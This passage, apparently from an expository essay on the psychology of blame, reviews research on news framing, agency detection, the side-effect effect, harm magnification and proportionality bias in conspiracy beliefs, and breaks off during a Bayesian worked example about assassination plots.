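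To learn about audiences, researchers have to show different versions of a story to different people. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar did this with television news in the 1980s and collected the results in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). He distinguished *episodic* reports, which cover a particular case or event, such as one homeless family, from *thematic* reports, which cover the issue in general, with background and trends. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares them to a telephoto lens and a wide-angle lens.

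For *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), Iyengar recruited people in Suffolk County, New York, and surveyed them before and after they watched videotaped reports on poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. He distinguished between responsibility for causing a problem and responsibility for dealing with it. According to Springer and Harwood's (2023) summary of his experiments, people who saw thematic reports tended to blame failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy. People who saw episodic reports about poverty were more likely to blame the poor.

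The effects differed between issues. In a 1992 review of the book, Prinz notes that episodic coverage of crime and terrorism raised support for the death penalty and for military action, while episodic coverage of poverty lowered support for government programmes. Framing mattered much less for unemployment, since viewers tended to blame the economy either way. In poverty reports, viewers blamed the person shown even though that person was the one suffering and not, as often in crime reports, the criminal. Journalists who illustrate a systemic harm with a sympathetic family may therefore lead their audience to think the family caused it.

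*Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs* (Iyengar, 1987) found that people's beliefs about what caused a national problem affected how they rated the president's performance.

Iyengar's categories differ somewhat from Burke's. An episodic report can describe circumstances at length, as the CBS film of the Camps did, and a thematic one can accuse a particular minister. Gross and D'Ambrosio came closer to Burke's contrast in *Framing Emotional Response* (2004). They gave students versions of a newspaper article about the 1992 Los Angeles riots, one of which blamed social conditions and another the rioters' irresponsibility and criminality. But the study was mainly about the students' emotions.

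Later experiments have produced more complicated results. For *Framing Persuasive Appeals* (2008), Gross ran two experiments with a newspaper column against mandatory minimum sentences. Some readers got a general argument, and others got the story of a woman who had received a harsh sentence. The story stirred more emotion, but apart from that effect, the general argument was more persuasive. Simmons (2019) tested two accounts of a police shooting, one about the officer's excellent record and one about racial differences between the police department and the community. He expected readers of the first to blame the officer and his superiors less, but the results were inconclusive. Readers' race and ideology had a clearer effect on whom they blamed.

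Amsalem and Zoizner, in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds. On average, framing had a medium-sized effect on attitudes and emotions and almost none on behaviour. The effects were also small in studies where people saw competing frames, as they usually do after a disaster, when the company, the victims' families and the investigators all give their own accounts.

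## How people infer an agent behind events

In the framing experiments, a reporter or columnist had already given the audience an explanation, but people also infer agents when nobody suggests one. The best-known demonstration is a silent film, about two and a half minutes long, that Heider and Simmel showed to undergraduates in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). It shows only a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

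Heider and Simmel asked the first group of 34 students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds. In a typical account, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, the two men fight, and she goes indoors to get out of the way. The remaining student described the shapes in geometric terms until near the end of her report, when she called the large triangle "he".

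Most viewers also saw a villain in the film. Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, and asked what kind of person the large triangle was. Thirty-five used words such as "aggressive", "mean", "bully" or "villain". Two students in this group thought the other shapes had provoked it by teasing, but this did little to improve how it was judged. Heider and Simmel attributed that to the way it fights, since it keeps hitting the small triangle when the small triangle is pinned against the wall.

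A third group watched the film backwards. Nearly all of them still saw people, but they no longer agreed on the story. Different viewers saw the large triangle as a prisoner whom the others had come to kill, a father quarrelling with his wife about their child, or Man struggling with Fate. The shapes were the same as before, so their movements had made one of them a villain when the film ran forwards.

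Writers often cite this experiment to show that people see minds everywhere. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, object that Heider and Simmel designed the shapes to move like agents, and that hardly anything else in nature moves that way. Later researchers found that viewers struggle to make sense of such films without some of the lifelike cues. On this view, the students correctly worked out what the film-makers were trying to portray, without believing that a triangle was in love.

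A later experiment shows how much the cues matter. In *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) showed people short, speeded-up clips of moving shapes and asked whether each movement was intentional. People said yes 96 per cent of the time when one shape chased another or did something similar, 55 per cent when shapes drifted at random, and 10 per cent when shapes bounced off each other and the walls as the laws of physics require. People had only two buttons to choose from, so 55 per cent is not far from guessing, but they saw intention much less often when they could see a mechanical cause.

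### Better safe than sorry

In 1980 the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed that belief in gods comes from mistaking other things for people or human-like beings. He argued that people keep making this mistake because it usually does little harm. A walker in the woods who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses very little, but could die by making the opposite mistake. The psychologist Justin Barrett later gave the supposed mechanism its usual name, the *hyperactive agency detection device*. It would be an evolved part of the mind that responds to the slightest sign of another being, and Barrett expected it to be most active when people feel in danger.

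Suppose a rustle in the bushes has probability *p* of being a predator. Ignoring a real predator (a miss) does harm *M*, and running from the wind (a false alarm) does harm *F*. Running is better whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently, whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, running is better whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand. An animal that follows this rule will nearly always be running from nothing, but it will still do better than an animal that runs less readily.

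The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to when to run, not what to believe. Someone can take an umbrella because there is a 20 per cent chance of rain without thinking it will rain, and a walker can back away from a shape while thinking it is probably a boulder. Willard and Russell-Wilks add that someone fleeing a predator doesn't need to work out what it thinks or wants, yet gods, ghosts and villains all have thoughts and desires.

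### What happened when researchers frightened people

If the device exists, frightened people should see more agents that aren't there. Maij and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 233 people. In four, people looked for a walking figure made of twelve moving dots among dozens of others. Some had just seen pictures of snakes and guns, and others listened to orchestral music like that in horror films. A fifth used the moving shapes, again with frightening music. In the sixth, people explored a dark basement in virtual reality while listening for voices hidden in white noise.

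None of this made people report more agents that weren't there. People were clearly more anxious in the basement than in a virtual desert, but if anything they heard slightly fewer voices. In five of the six experiments, people who were unsure also leaned towards saying that nobody was present, the opposite of what a hypersensitive device should produce. Only in the experiment with moving shapes did people lean, very slightly, towards seeing an intention.

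These experiments have weaknesses, most of which Maij and colleagues point out themselves. One set of frightening pictures was no more frightening than the comparison pictures of dirty toilets and cockroaches. The laboratory was also safe, and the threats were unrelated to the task, since seeing a picture of a snake gives people no reason to expect a human figure made of dots. People did make many mistakes, reporting an agent or an intention in about a quarter of the trials that had none.

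Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, tried to fix the mismatch between the threat and the task. They sent 199 people into a foggy virtual forest and asked them to press a button whenever they noticed one of the beings that lived there. The forest was empty. People told that the beings were hostile pressed the button 4.9 times on average, compared with 3.1 times for people told that they were neutral. A few people pressed very often, and the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = .060), but a further test could not rule out a real effect. More anxious people also pressed the button more, but they reported their anxiety afterwards, and thinking that something was following them could well have caused it.

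The evidence that threat makes people see agents is unsettled, though a couple of other studies did find an effect. The evidence that people have a special mental device for detecting agents is even weaker. Willard and Russell-Wilks say that almost thirty years of research have produced none. That is a little too strong, given the studies that found an effect, but people who still cite the device confidently are further from the truth.

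### Expectation and explanation

Marc Andersen, who studies religion at Aarhus University, thinks a general feature of perception can account for the same mistakes. Andersen (2017), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, starts from the theory that the brain is constantly guessing what has caused the signals it receives. It weighs each guess roughly as Bayes' rule recommends:

P(guess | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | guess) × P(guess)

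The last term is the *prior*, or how likely the guess was before the evidence came in. In good light, what people perceive depends mostly on the evidence. In fog or darkness, the evidence fits several guesses about equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Andersen's example is someone whose shoe bumps into something at night. They will probably feel a snake if they are in a snake pit and a stone if they are in a stone quarry. The same reasoning applies to agents and objects, so people who expect tumbleweed should see tumbleweed that isn't there.

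Andersen and colleagues later tested the idea in an empty virtual forest of their own. People who had been led to expect many beings reported more of them than people who expected few, and poor visibility also raised the number. Research on the "God helmet" is consistent with this. The neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that the helmet, which produces weak magnetic fields, could make 80 per cent of people sense an invisible presence. A Swedish team borrowed the equipment and tested it without telling the wearers or the experimenters whether it was on. The magnetic field made no difference. Some wearers had strange experiences anyway, and their suggestibility was the best predictor.

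If Andersen is right, learned expectations matter more than any inherited fear of predators, and someone raised on stories about plotters will think a plot more likely before seeing any evidence. But his theory is mainly about perception, and a bank crash is not much like a rustle in the bushes, because people usually learn about it from the news and have weeks to think it over.

Willard and Russell-Wilks's account fits this slower kind of judgement better. They argue that people want explanations for important events and attribute them to minds when they can't find a simpler cause. Minds are familiar, and people may be able to influence them, which is a comfort during a drought or an epidemic. Explaining events this way takes effort and practice, unlike a reflex. The account also explains why people give up such beliefs when a better explanation spreads. For example, rainmaking rituals declined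 in China because people acquired a different idea of what causes rain, not because anyone had shown that the rituals failed.

People can blame an agent even when they know the physical cause. In the 1930s, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa blamed witchcraft when a granary collapsed on some people. He told them that termites had eaten the supports, which they already knew. Termites explained why the granary fell, but the Azande cared about why it fell just then, on those particular people. The same could happen after a systemic harm. An economist can explain why a million people lost their jobs in a recession, and someone who lost one may still want to know who picked them.

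This account has less direct testing behind it than the accompanying criticism of the device, and most of its examples concern religion. Still, several claims hold without the device. People quickly recognise agents when the cues are present. They make mistakes when the evidence is poor and they expect someone to be there, and people who more readily see intentions in moving shapes also tend to believe more conspiracy theories. People also use minds to explain things that matter to them when they have no other explanation. Three other lines of research are more useful for understanding villains, because they deal with what people conclude once they know something bad has happened.

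### The chairman who didn't care

For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a public park in Manhattan to read a short story. Half of them read a version in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, and the environment is harmed.

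Half the participants read a story in which a chairman doesn't care about the environment and a programme goes ahead and harms it. Eighty-two per cent of them said that he harmed the environment intentionally. The other half read the same story with the word "help" in place of "harm", and 77 per cent of them said that he had *not* helped the environment intentionally.

This is odd, because the chairman's state of mind is the same in both stories. He wants the profit, foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it. Knobe's results suggest that the badness of an outcome affects whether we think somebody meant to cause it, although most people would assume that we decide this before we decide whether to blame them. He found the same pattern with 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers up a hill. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77 per cent said the lieutenant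 had done so intentionally, compared with only 30 per cent when it took them out of danger. Across the two experiments, people gave the harmful characters 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

Knobe's two samples from a park were small, but the *side-effect effect* has held up better than many famous findings in psychology. In 2018 the psychologist Richard Klein and a large group of colleagues repeated the chairman experiment with nearly 8,000 people in many countries and found a bigger gap between the harm and help versions than Knobe had.

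Researchers disagree about why people call the chairman's harm intentional. Some suspect that people don't really think it was, and say so only because "no" would sound like excusing him. But when researchers let people condemn him in another way, by saying that he knowingly did harm and deserved the blame, most still called the harm intentional. The word "intentionally" may be part of the problem, since in one of these tests half the people agreed both that he had harmed the environment intentionally and that he had not harmed it intentionally. Other researchers attribute the result to the phrase "I don't care at all", which makes the chairman sound hostile as well as indifferent. But people still gave more blame for harm than praise for help when a milder wording said that the character was simply unable to take the side effect into account.

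Under the definition of an agentless harm, the chairman's pollution qualifies, because nobody was aiming at it. Most people in the park would not have accepted that description. This probably accounts for a good many villains in stories about systems, which often contain somebody who knew what might happen and went ahead for other reasons, as the executives at Countrywide did. Audiences can go from "they knew" to "they meant it" without any false information about what these people did. (Whether the damage then looks larger as well is a separate question.)

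The effect is limited to cases where someone foresaw the harm, though. If nobody in the company had known about the pollution, Knobe's experiment would give no reason to expect people to call it intentional. It is also unclear whether the people Knobe surveyed made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether a side effect can be intentional, and the chairman deserves plenty of blame either way.

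### Suffering without a culprit

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued that people understand moral events as involving two parties, one who acts and one who suffers. In their theory, when people can see only the one who suffers, they feel that something is missing and look for a mind that caused the suffering.

In an experiment Gray and Wegner described in 2010, people read about a family picnicking in a valley when the water suddenly rises. In one version the flood only spoils their lunch, and in the other the whole family drowns. Some readers learned that a malicious dam worker had caused the flood, and others learned of no human cause. They were then asked how far the event was part of God's plan. Readers were most inclined to see it as God's plan when the family had died and there was no dam worker to blame, which suggests that they had less need of God as an explanation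 when they could blame a person.

They also reported that belief in God was stronger in American states where people suffered more from harms such as illness and early death. This is much weaker evidence, because states differ in many other ways and people who are suffering may turn to God for comfort without blaming him.

Some experiments on quite different subjects also suggest that people more readily see an agent behind bad events. Maij and colleagues describe one by Carey Morewedge, in which people played a game where one player offers to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. People who got a bad result were more likely to think they had been playing against a human rather than a computer. In another study, people attributed more intention to threatening natural events, such as a volcanic eruption, than to pleasant ones, such as a sunset. An eruption is also more sudden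 than a sunset, which might account for some of the difference. In their own data, Maij and colleagues found that fear induced in the laboratory had no effect, but people who generally thought the world was dangerous were slightly more likely to report agents.

An earlier experiment by Gray and Wegner suggests that people prefer some culprits to others. In one version, a man knocks over a tray of glasses and a baby gets hurt, and in the other, the baby knocks over the tray and the man gets hurt. People held the man more responsible than the baby. But when Klein's group repeated the experiment with about 8,000 people, the baby still scored 3.8 on a responsibility scale from 1 to 7. The experiment had no version in which nobody was hurt, so it can't show that the injury was the reason for this score, but it does suggest that people will hold someone responsible even if they think that person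 has a very limited mind.

Unlike Knobe's effect, the theory explains why people might look for an agent when none has been mentioned. It is less good at predicting which agent they will identify, or whether they will accept the weather as the cause. God is a special case because believers already think he exists and controls floods. A reader who says that a drowning was part of God's plan hasn't invented an agent, and may not think of God as a villain.

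### Traffic jams, ink and the missing leader

Years before Abbott wrote about the habit, researchers in education were watching students put somebody in charge of emergent processes.

Mitchel Resnick, of the MIT Media Lab, called the habit the "centralized mindset". In the early 1990s he gave high-school students StarLogo, a programming language that let them write simple rules for hundreds of creatures or cars and watch what happened. Two of the students, who were learning to drive, simulated traffic. Their cars slowed down when another car was close ahead and otherwise sped up. They also included a police radar trap, and a jam formed behind it. They then removed the trap, expecting traffic to flow smoothly, but jams still formed, drifting backwards along the road while the cars in them moved forwards. The students had assumed that a jam must have a particular cause, such as a radar trap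 or an accident, but small differences in the spacing between cars were enough to create one.

Resnick described this work in *Turtles, Termites, and Traffic Jams* (1994). He worked closely with a small number of students, so his book shows in detail how the mistake happens but is weak evidence of how common it is. It also shows that people can make the mistake without blaming a person. The students wanted a single cause, which could be a villain but could also be something without intentions, such as a radar trap.

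The psychologist Michelene Chi has studied the problem more systematically, mostly through school science. When a drop of ink falls into a glass of water, the ink and water molecules collide and move at random. More ink leaves the crowded part of the glass than enters it because there is more ink there to leave, so the colour spreads until it is even. The molecules keep moving just as much after that. Students often say instead that the ink molecules are trying to reach the clear water, or that they stop once they have spread out.

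In a 2012 article, Chi and colleagues argued that students get this wrong because they apply a *direct-causal schema*, a general pattern for understanding events that they have learned largely from stories. In this pattern, some participants matter more than others, they act in sequence, and their actions lead towards the result. The schema works well for the circulation of the blood, which happens in stages, but not for diffusion or natural selection, where all the participants interact at once and none of them is working towards the overall pattern. Chi thinks most students have no alternative schema, which would explain why telling them the right answer so often fails.

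If so, teaching the missing schema should reduce the error, and to some extent it does. James Slotta and Chi (2006) taught undergraduates the general features of emergent processes and then had them study electric current, which the training hadn't covered. These students explained current better than students without the training. In the 2012 study, younger students who learned the emergent schema went on to learn more about diffusion. Resnick also saw his students improve as they built more simulations, though they tended to slip back into looking for a leader.

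The implications for public disasters are less clear, because the tests came soon after the lessons and covered subjects in which nobody had suffered a loss or stood to gain by blaming someone. Molecules also have no aims, so a student who says that ink wants to spread out is wrong about both the individual molecules and the ink as a whole. People in a market, such as the Oklahoma cotton farmers, do have aims. Anyone who looks for aims there will find them, and it takes a further step to see that nobody intended the overall result.

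## Whether intended harm looks larger than the same harm unintended

People who decide that someone meant to do harm may also change their minds about how much harm was done. This is easily confused with judging how wrong the act was or how much punishment it deserves. *Prioritizing Intent in Judgments of Intergroup and Intragroup Harms* (Yonas, 2025) describes an experiment in which young children heard about a child who threw away another child's cupcake after mistaking its paper bag for rubbish. Older children were less likely than younger ones to want a punishment, and most adults would agree with them. But the amount of damage, one cupcake, is the same whether or not the child knew what was in the bag.

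*Harm magnification* means judging the same damage to be larger when somebody intended it. Intent has a very large effect on the other two judgements, which is not obviously a mistake. In *Moral contamination*, people rated the immorality of knocking a child to the ground and breaking the child's arm at 6.1 on average if the person meant to do it, and 0.6 if not. The injury was the same in both versions, and people could give these ratings without misjudging it.

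According to *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026), people judge how wrong an act was mostly by what the person had in mind, but they punish the same reckless act more harshly when it happens to do severe harm. They do this partly because they infer that the person must have been more careless, and partly because of the harm itself. So anyone who already wants to punish somebody has a motive to find a lot of damage.

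### The chief executive and the river

The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, then at Princeton University, tested for harm magnification in a series of studies published in 2013. In the first, people read about the chief executive of a profit-sharing company whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had chosen a bad investment on purpose so that his employees would work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount in both versions. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that 80 people rated the harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and that those who thought he had acted deliberately gave ratings 39 per cent higher.

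This result is suggestive, but it can be explained without assuming that readers made a mistake. Learning that your boss cut your pay to make you work harder is unpleasant in itself and gives you reason to worry about next year. A reader who considered this would be right to say that the employees were worse off than if the harm had been unintended, even though their pay was the same.

The second test had a correct answer, which makes its result harder to dismiss. Fifty-five people read about a town that was short of water and then watched a list of the losses go by on a screen, such as $80 to replace medical supplies and $600 in lost crops. The items appeared too quickly to add up carefully, so people had to estimate the total, which was $2,862. The group that read that a man had deliberately diverted the river estimated $5,120 on average, almost 80 per cent too high. The other group's average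 was $2,753, which was nearly right, so the gap came from exaggerating the intended harm rather than playing down the unintended harm.

Accounts disagree about what the second group read. According to Scientific American, the man diverted the river by accident. The Association for Psychological Science, whose journal published the research, says there was a drought, and Thinking Slowly's *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post about the studies, also describes a town with too little rain. The second group probably read about a drought, since two accounts agree on it and one comes from the publisher.

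If the river study's comparison was with a drought, only one of the two stories had a person and an intention in it, so the study can't show on its own which of these raised the estimates. The study of the chief executive can, because he loses the money in both versions, but it had no correct answer to compare the estimates with.

### Ruling out other explanations

People who were angry with the man might have deliberately exaggerated the town's losses as a protest. Ames and Fiske therefore paid some people for accuracy, so that exaggerating would cost them money, but the gap remained.

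People could also have misunderstood what they were being asked for. Courts distinguish *compensatory* damages, which make up for what the victim lost, from *punitive* damages, which punish the wrongdoer. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2010), in *Breach Is For Suckers*, write that ordinary people expect the damages for a broken contract to reflect how badly the other side behaved, although in legal theory that shouldn't matter. Someone who thinks this way and has only one box to fill in may add the punishment to the losses. So Ames and Fiske gave people two boxes, one for the sum of the numbers they had just seen and one for punitive damages. People who believed the harm was intentional still put too much in the first box.

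Ames and Fiske proposed that people who want to blame somebody exaggerate the damage to build a case against them. In some of the studies, they measured how much people wanted to blame, condemn and punish the person responsible. This desire largely accounted for the effect of intent, in the sense that people who read about an intended harm wanted to blame more, and those who wanted to blame more gave higher estimates. Statisticians call this *mediation*. Thinking Slowly points out that Ames and Fiske could test for it only where a person had caused the harm in both versions, because there is nobody to blame when the cause is a lack of rain.

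Mediation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers controlled what people read but only measured how much they wanted to blame. Someone who thinks the employees suffered terribly will also want to blame the chief executive more, so the data would look much the same if seeing greater harm increased the desire to blame, rather than the reverse.

Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, tried to measure the motive to blame more directly, with methods from animal research. Psychologists can test whether a rat wants something by seeing whether it chooses that thing over other attractive options and how hard it will work to get it. In the first of the two main experiments, people could blame, condemn and punish the wrongdoer or do other appealing tasks. They were more likely to choose blaming if the harm was intentional. The second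 experiment measured how much effort people put into blaming, how fast they did it and how long they kept going.

These experiments make it considerably more plausible that people who read about an intended harm want to blame someone, and don't merely agree on a questionnaire that he is blameworthy. They add little evidence for or against the second half of the explanation, that wanting to blame someone makes people see more damage.

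Intent may also change how people see the victim. Scientific American describes an experiment by a different group, at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, in which a nurse cuts off the food supply of Ann, a woman in a persistent vegetative state. The nurse does this deliberately in one version and unintentionally in the other. People who read the deliberate version thought Ann had more mental capacities, although a nurse's intentions can't affect a patient's brain. The nurse is the cause in both versions, so this study avoids the difficulty with the drought. It measures how much of a mind people think Ann has rather than how much she was harmed, but a patient who can feel more can also suffer more.

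### Human-caused harm and intended harm

Several other experiments compare harm from people with harm from nature, and writers sometimes cite them as if they tested intent. Siegrist and Sütterlin ran four such experiments for *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (2014). People judged the same bad outcome, such as a given number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. People's feelings about the situation fully accounted for the difference. People given identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power also judged nuclear power more harshly.

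People cause oil spills, but usually not intentionally, so these experiments test whether it matters that people caused the harm. The study of the chief executive tests whether it also matters that they intended it. Psychologists who study blame treat these as two steps. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) write that people "blame people, not physics", so someone assigning blame must first establish that an agent caused the event, and then whether the agent intended it.

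People cause most systemic harms without intending them, as with the Oklahoma cotton surplus and the crash of 2008. If a human cause alone makes damage look worse, these harms should look worse than a drought, even if nobody presents them as the work of a villain. If damage looks worse only when it is intended, they should look about as bad as the drought. Siegrist and Sütterlin's results favour the first possibility, though "more negatively evaluated" is vague. People can dislike an oil spill more than a natural disaster while believing that both killed the same number of birds.

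*The climate change beliefs fallacy* (2020) offers some evidence from real disasters too, the hurricanes of 2017. People who believed that human activity causes climate change thought the hurricanes had worse consequences, and had caused more suffering, than did people who put climate change down to natural processes. The paper calls this a fallacy because the suffering depends on the damage, not on what caused the hurricane. That is true, but the two groups already held different beliefs and probably differed in many other ways, such as their politics and what news they had seen. Someone who had read more about the hurricanes might have known more about the suffering. The paper also recommends telling the public about the link between such events and human behaviour, since this may make people take the consequences more seriously, but by its own reasoning this would work by encouraging the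 fallacy.

### Giving the wrongdoer a face

A villain in a story is usually a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, tested whether that alone makes people harsher. In their game, players could share their money with a group or keep it, and those who had shared could then pay to punish those who hadn't. Players punished an identified wrongdoer more than an unidentified one, even when the identification told them nothing meaningful about the person, and their anger accounted for the difference.

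This finding is about punishment, not harm magnification, because the selfish player had cost the group the same amount either way and nobody had to estimate it.

Later studies have also contradicted it, as Blanke and Twardawski report in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. In one, people punished minor offences such as littering more leniently if they knew who had done it. In another, about accusations of sexual harassment, people thought better of an identified offender and were less willing to support action against him. Blanke and Twardawski suspect that the effect depends on who is punishing. Small and Loewenstein's players had lost money themselves, while most of the people in the later studies were onlookers. Victims may get angrier when the offender is identified, while onlookers may start to see that person's side. Blanke and Twardawski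 designed an experiment to test this, and Peer Community in Registered Reports accepted the plan in 2024, before they had collected any data.

If they are right, naming a culprit could backfire, because most newspaper readers are onlookers to a disaster, and a name and photograph might make them judge the culprit less harshly. But a newspaper that names a culprit usually also gives a motive, which the experiments on identification left out by design.

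### How solid the finding is

The samples of 80 and 55 people were small, especially once the researchers had split each into groups, and large effects found in small studies are often overestimates. Everyone read a short made-up story about strangers, with no other version of events to compare it with. The losses in the river study were shown too quickly to add up, which left a lot of room for guessing. People could hardly have been off by $2,258 if they had seen a printed total. This limits the finding, but the finding is still relevant because real damage figures are often rough estimates too, particularly in the first days after a disaster.

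No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of the 2013 experiments, using the same materials and more people. Psychologists have done this for a related effect. In 2002 Royzman and Baron found that people consider causing harm as a by-product more moral than causing it directly. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* repeated one of their studies with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online, and found the same preference in both groups, though weaker than in the original. Harm magnification might also replicate but more weakly, though that is only a guess.

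The best independent evidence comes from *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020), which used different materials. In this study, 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people with no legal training read short stories in which one person hurts another, either deliberately or by accident. The range of injuries was the same in both sets. Participants rated the morality of the act, the punishment it deserved and the severity of the harm on separate nine-point scales. Intent affected all three ratings, with effect sizes of 0.87 for punishment, 0.78 for morality and 0.51 for severity on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. The effect on severity was the smallest but still large, and it appeared even among the legal professionals, who assess harm as part of their work.

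Baez and colleagues conclude that legal training reduces some biases, because the judges and attorneys rated accidental harms as less severe than the untrained group did. But the experts rated intended harms about the same as everyone else did, so the gap between intended and accidental harm was wider among the experts. If harm magnification is that gap, they showed more of it. It is hard to say who was mistaken, since a nine-point scale has no correct answer. Participants were also asked how harmful the action was, and some may have taken that to be partly about the person who did it.

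Other ratings raise the same problem. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, Black and White participants rated the harm in a case of cultural appropriation at 4.5 on average when the person had bad intentions, 3.0 in a control version and 2.3 when the intentions were good. But the intention behind an insult is arguably part of the injury, so people who say a malicious insult hurts more aren't making an error. The strongest evidence for a real error still comes from a single kind of task, involving one river and a list of losses.

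### Why intent might deserve the extra attention

Even if people exaggerate intended harm, they may have good reasons for paying more attention to it. A man who diverts a river on purpose may do it again. He can also pick the driest month and find a way round the town's precautions, whereas a drought does not adapt to them. Ames and Fiske acknowledged something like this in 2015, when they linked the response to intent with the need to predict and control what other people do.

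Suppose the man has a 30 per cent chance of diverting the river again next year, the drought has a 10 per cent chance of returning, and either would cost the town another $2,862. The town should then be willing to spend up to about $860 to stop the man for certain, but only about $290 to protect itself completely from the drought. It can therefore treat the two threats very differently while agreeing that they have done the same damage so far.

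CALI's *Punitive Damages*, a chapter for law students, sets out a similar legal argument for punitive damages. If someone who commits assaults is caught only half the time, and pays only for the harm done in those assaults, he will expect to pay for half the harm he does, which won't deter him enough. If each assault does harm *H* and the chance of catching him is *p*, he has to pay *H*/*p* when he is caught, which in this case is double the harm. People who do harm deliberately are more likely to hide it, so it makes sense to charge them more.

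This is a good reason to punish intended harm more heavily and work harder to prevent it, but not to overestimate the damage it did. In the example, the town spends more because the harm might be repeated. If it had also overestimated last year's losses, it would be counting the man's malice twice.

The argument also assumes that intent is a good guide to whether harm will happen again. It often is for an ordinary crime, but for a systemic harm the incentive may be a better guide. Oklahoma's cotton farmers, for example, meant no harm, but they had the same reason to overplant the following year.

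People also weigh intent unevenly, which suggests they aren't simply trying to predict who will do harm next. Yonas gave Black and White Americans stories such as one about a White person who refuses to sit next to a Black person. In most of the studies, White participants gave more weight to the person's intent than Black participants did, and chose lighter punishments. The difference disappeared when both people in the story belonged to the same group. People can therefore use intent to excuse members of their own group as well as to work out who is dangerous.

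### From damage estimates to budgets

Ames and Fiske thought their findings might help to explain how governments spend money. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they suggested that policymakers sometimes put too much into preventing murders and terrorist attacks, and too little into problems such as global warming and malnutrition, partly because intent makes the damage itself seem larger. (The psychologist Daniel Gilbert's better-known claim, that threats without an enemy fail to alarm people, is about fear and not about estimates of damage.)

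None of the experiments measured a budget. The explanation works only if the people who set budgets rely on their own impressions of the damage, and they often have death counts and cost estimates compiled by others. They would also have to be overspending, but a government may spend heavily on terrorism because it expects a much worse attack, which is the same reason the town spends more on the man than on the drought. A better test would ask officials to divide money between two threats, only one of them deliberate, with the same printed losses and the same chance of happening again.

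Spending can also be very uneven between harms that nobody intended. Small (2010) estimated that AIDS, malaria, famine and unsafe water were killing more than 660,000 people every month, almost double the combined death toll of the Asian tsunami, Hurricane Katrina and the 2005 earthquake in Kashmir. Yet donors gave an average of $37 for each victim of the Kashmir earthquake, which had less press coverage than the other two disasters, and $3 for each malaria patient. One explanation Small considers is that people respond more to a sudden loss than to a condition that stays the same. Intent can't explain the difference, because nobody caused the earthquake or malaria on purpose.

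## Large events, large causes and conspiracy explanations

In harm magnification, people judge damage to be larger because they think it was intended. They may also reason in the opposite direction, from the size of an event to the kind of cause it must have had. *Proportionality bias* is the expectation that a large event must have a large cause. Gagliardi (2023), in *The role of cognitive biases in conspiracy beliefs*, illustrates it with superstitious craps players, who roll the dice gently when they need a low number and hard when they need a high one. Similarly, one man with a mail-order rifle can seem too small a cause for President Kennedy's death, and a conspiracy can seem a more fitting one.

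### The president who lives or dies

In 1979, Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques told readers that a sniper had shot at a fictional president, and asked them to rate how likely it was that the sniper belonged to a conspiracy or had acted alone. The sniper killed the president in one version and missed in the other. According to Gagliardi, readers were more inclined to believe in a conspiracy when the president died.

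Leman and Cinnirella found the same thing in *A major event has a major cause* (2007). They gave each of 64 people one of four versions of a similar story and asked them to rate eight statements about it. People who believed many real-world conspiracy theories were no more likely to make the inference than anyone else, though they were more likely to doubt the reported details. With about sixteen readers per version, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between believers and sceptics.

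In both experiments, the choice was between a man who shot at the president alone and one who had accomplices. Somebody meant to kill the president either way, so the results can't show that a large event makes people prefer a villain to an accident. Van Prooijen and Van Dijk (2014), in *When consequence size predicts belief in conspiracy theories*, came closer to testing that, because their story was about a car crash that an opposition leader in an African country either died in or survived. Readers suspected a conspiracy more if he died, but only if they were taking the perspective of the country's citizens.

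### What a death is evidence of

McCauley and Jacques offered an explanation other than bias for why people suspect a plot when an attack kills its target. If conspirators succeed more often than lone attackers, the death is some evidence of a plot.

Suppose that 20 per cent of attacks on presidents are plots, and that plots succeed 50 per cent of the time and lone attackers 25 per cent. Out of 1,000 attacks, 200 would be plots and 800 would be by lone attackers.

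| Outcome | Plots | Lone attackers | Share that are plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| President dies | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| President survives | 100 | 600 | 14% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a death:

P(plot | death) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 33%

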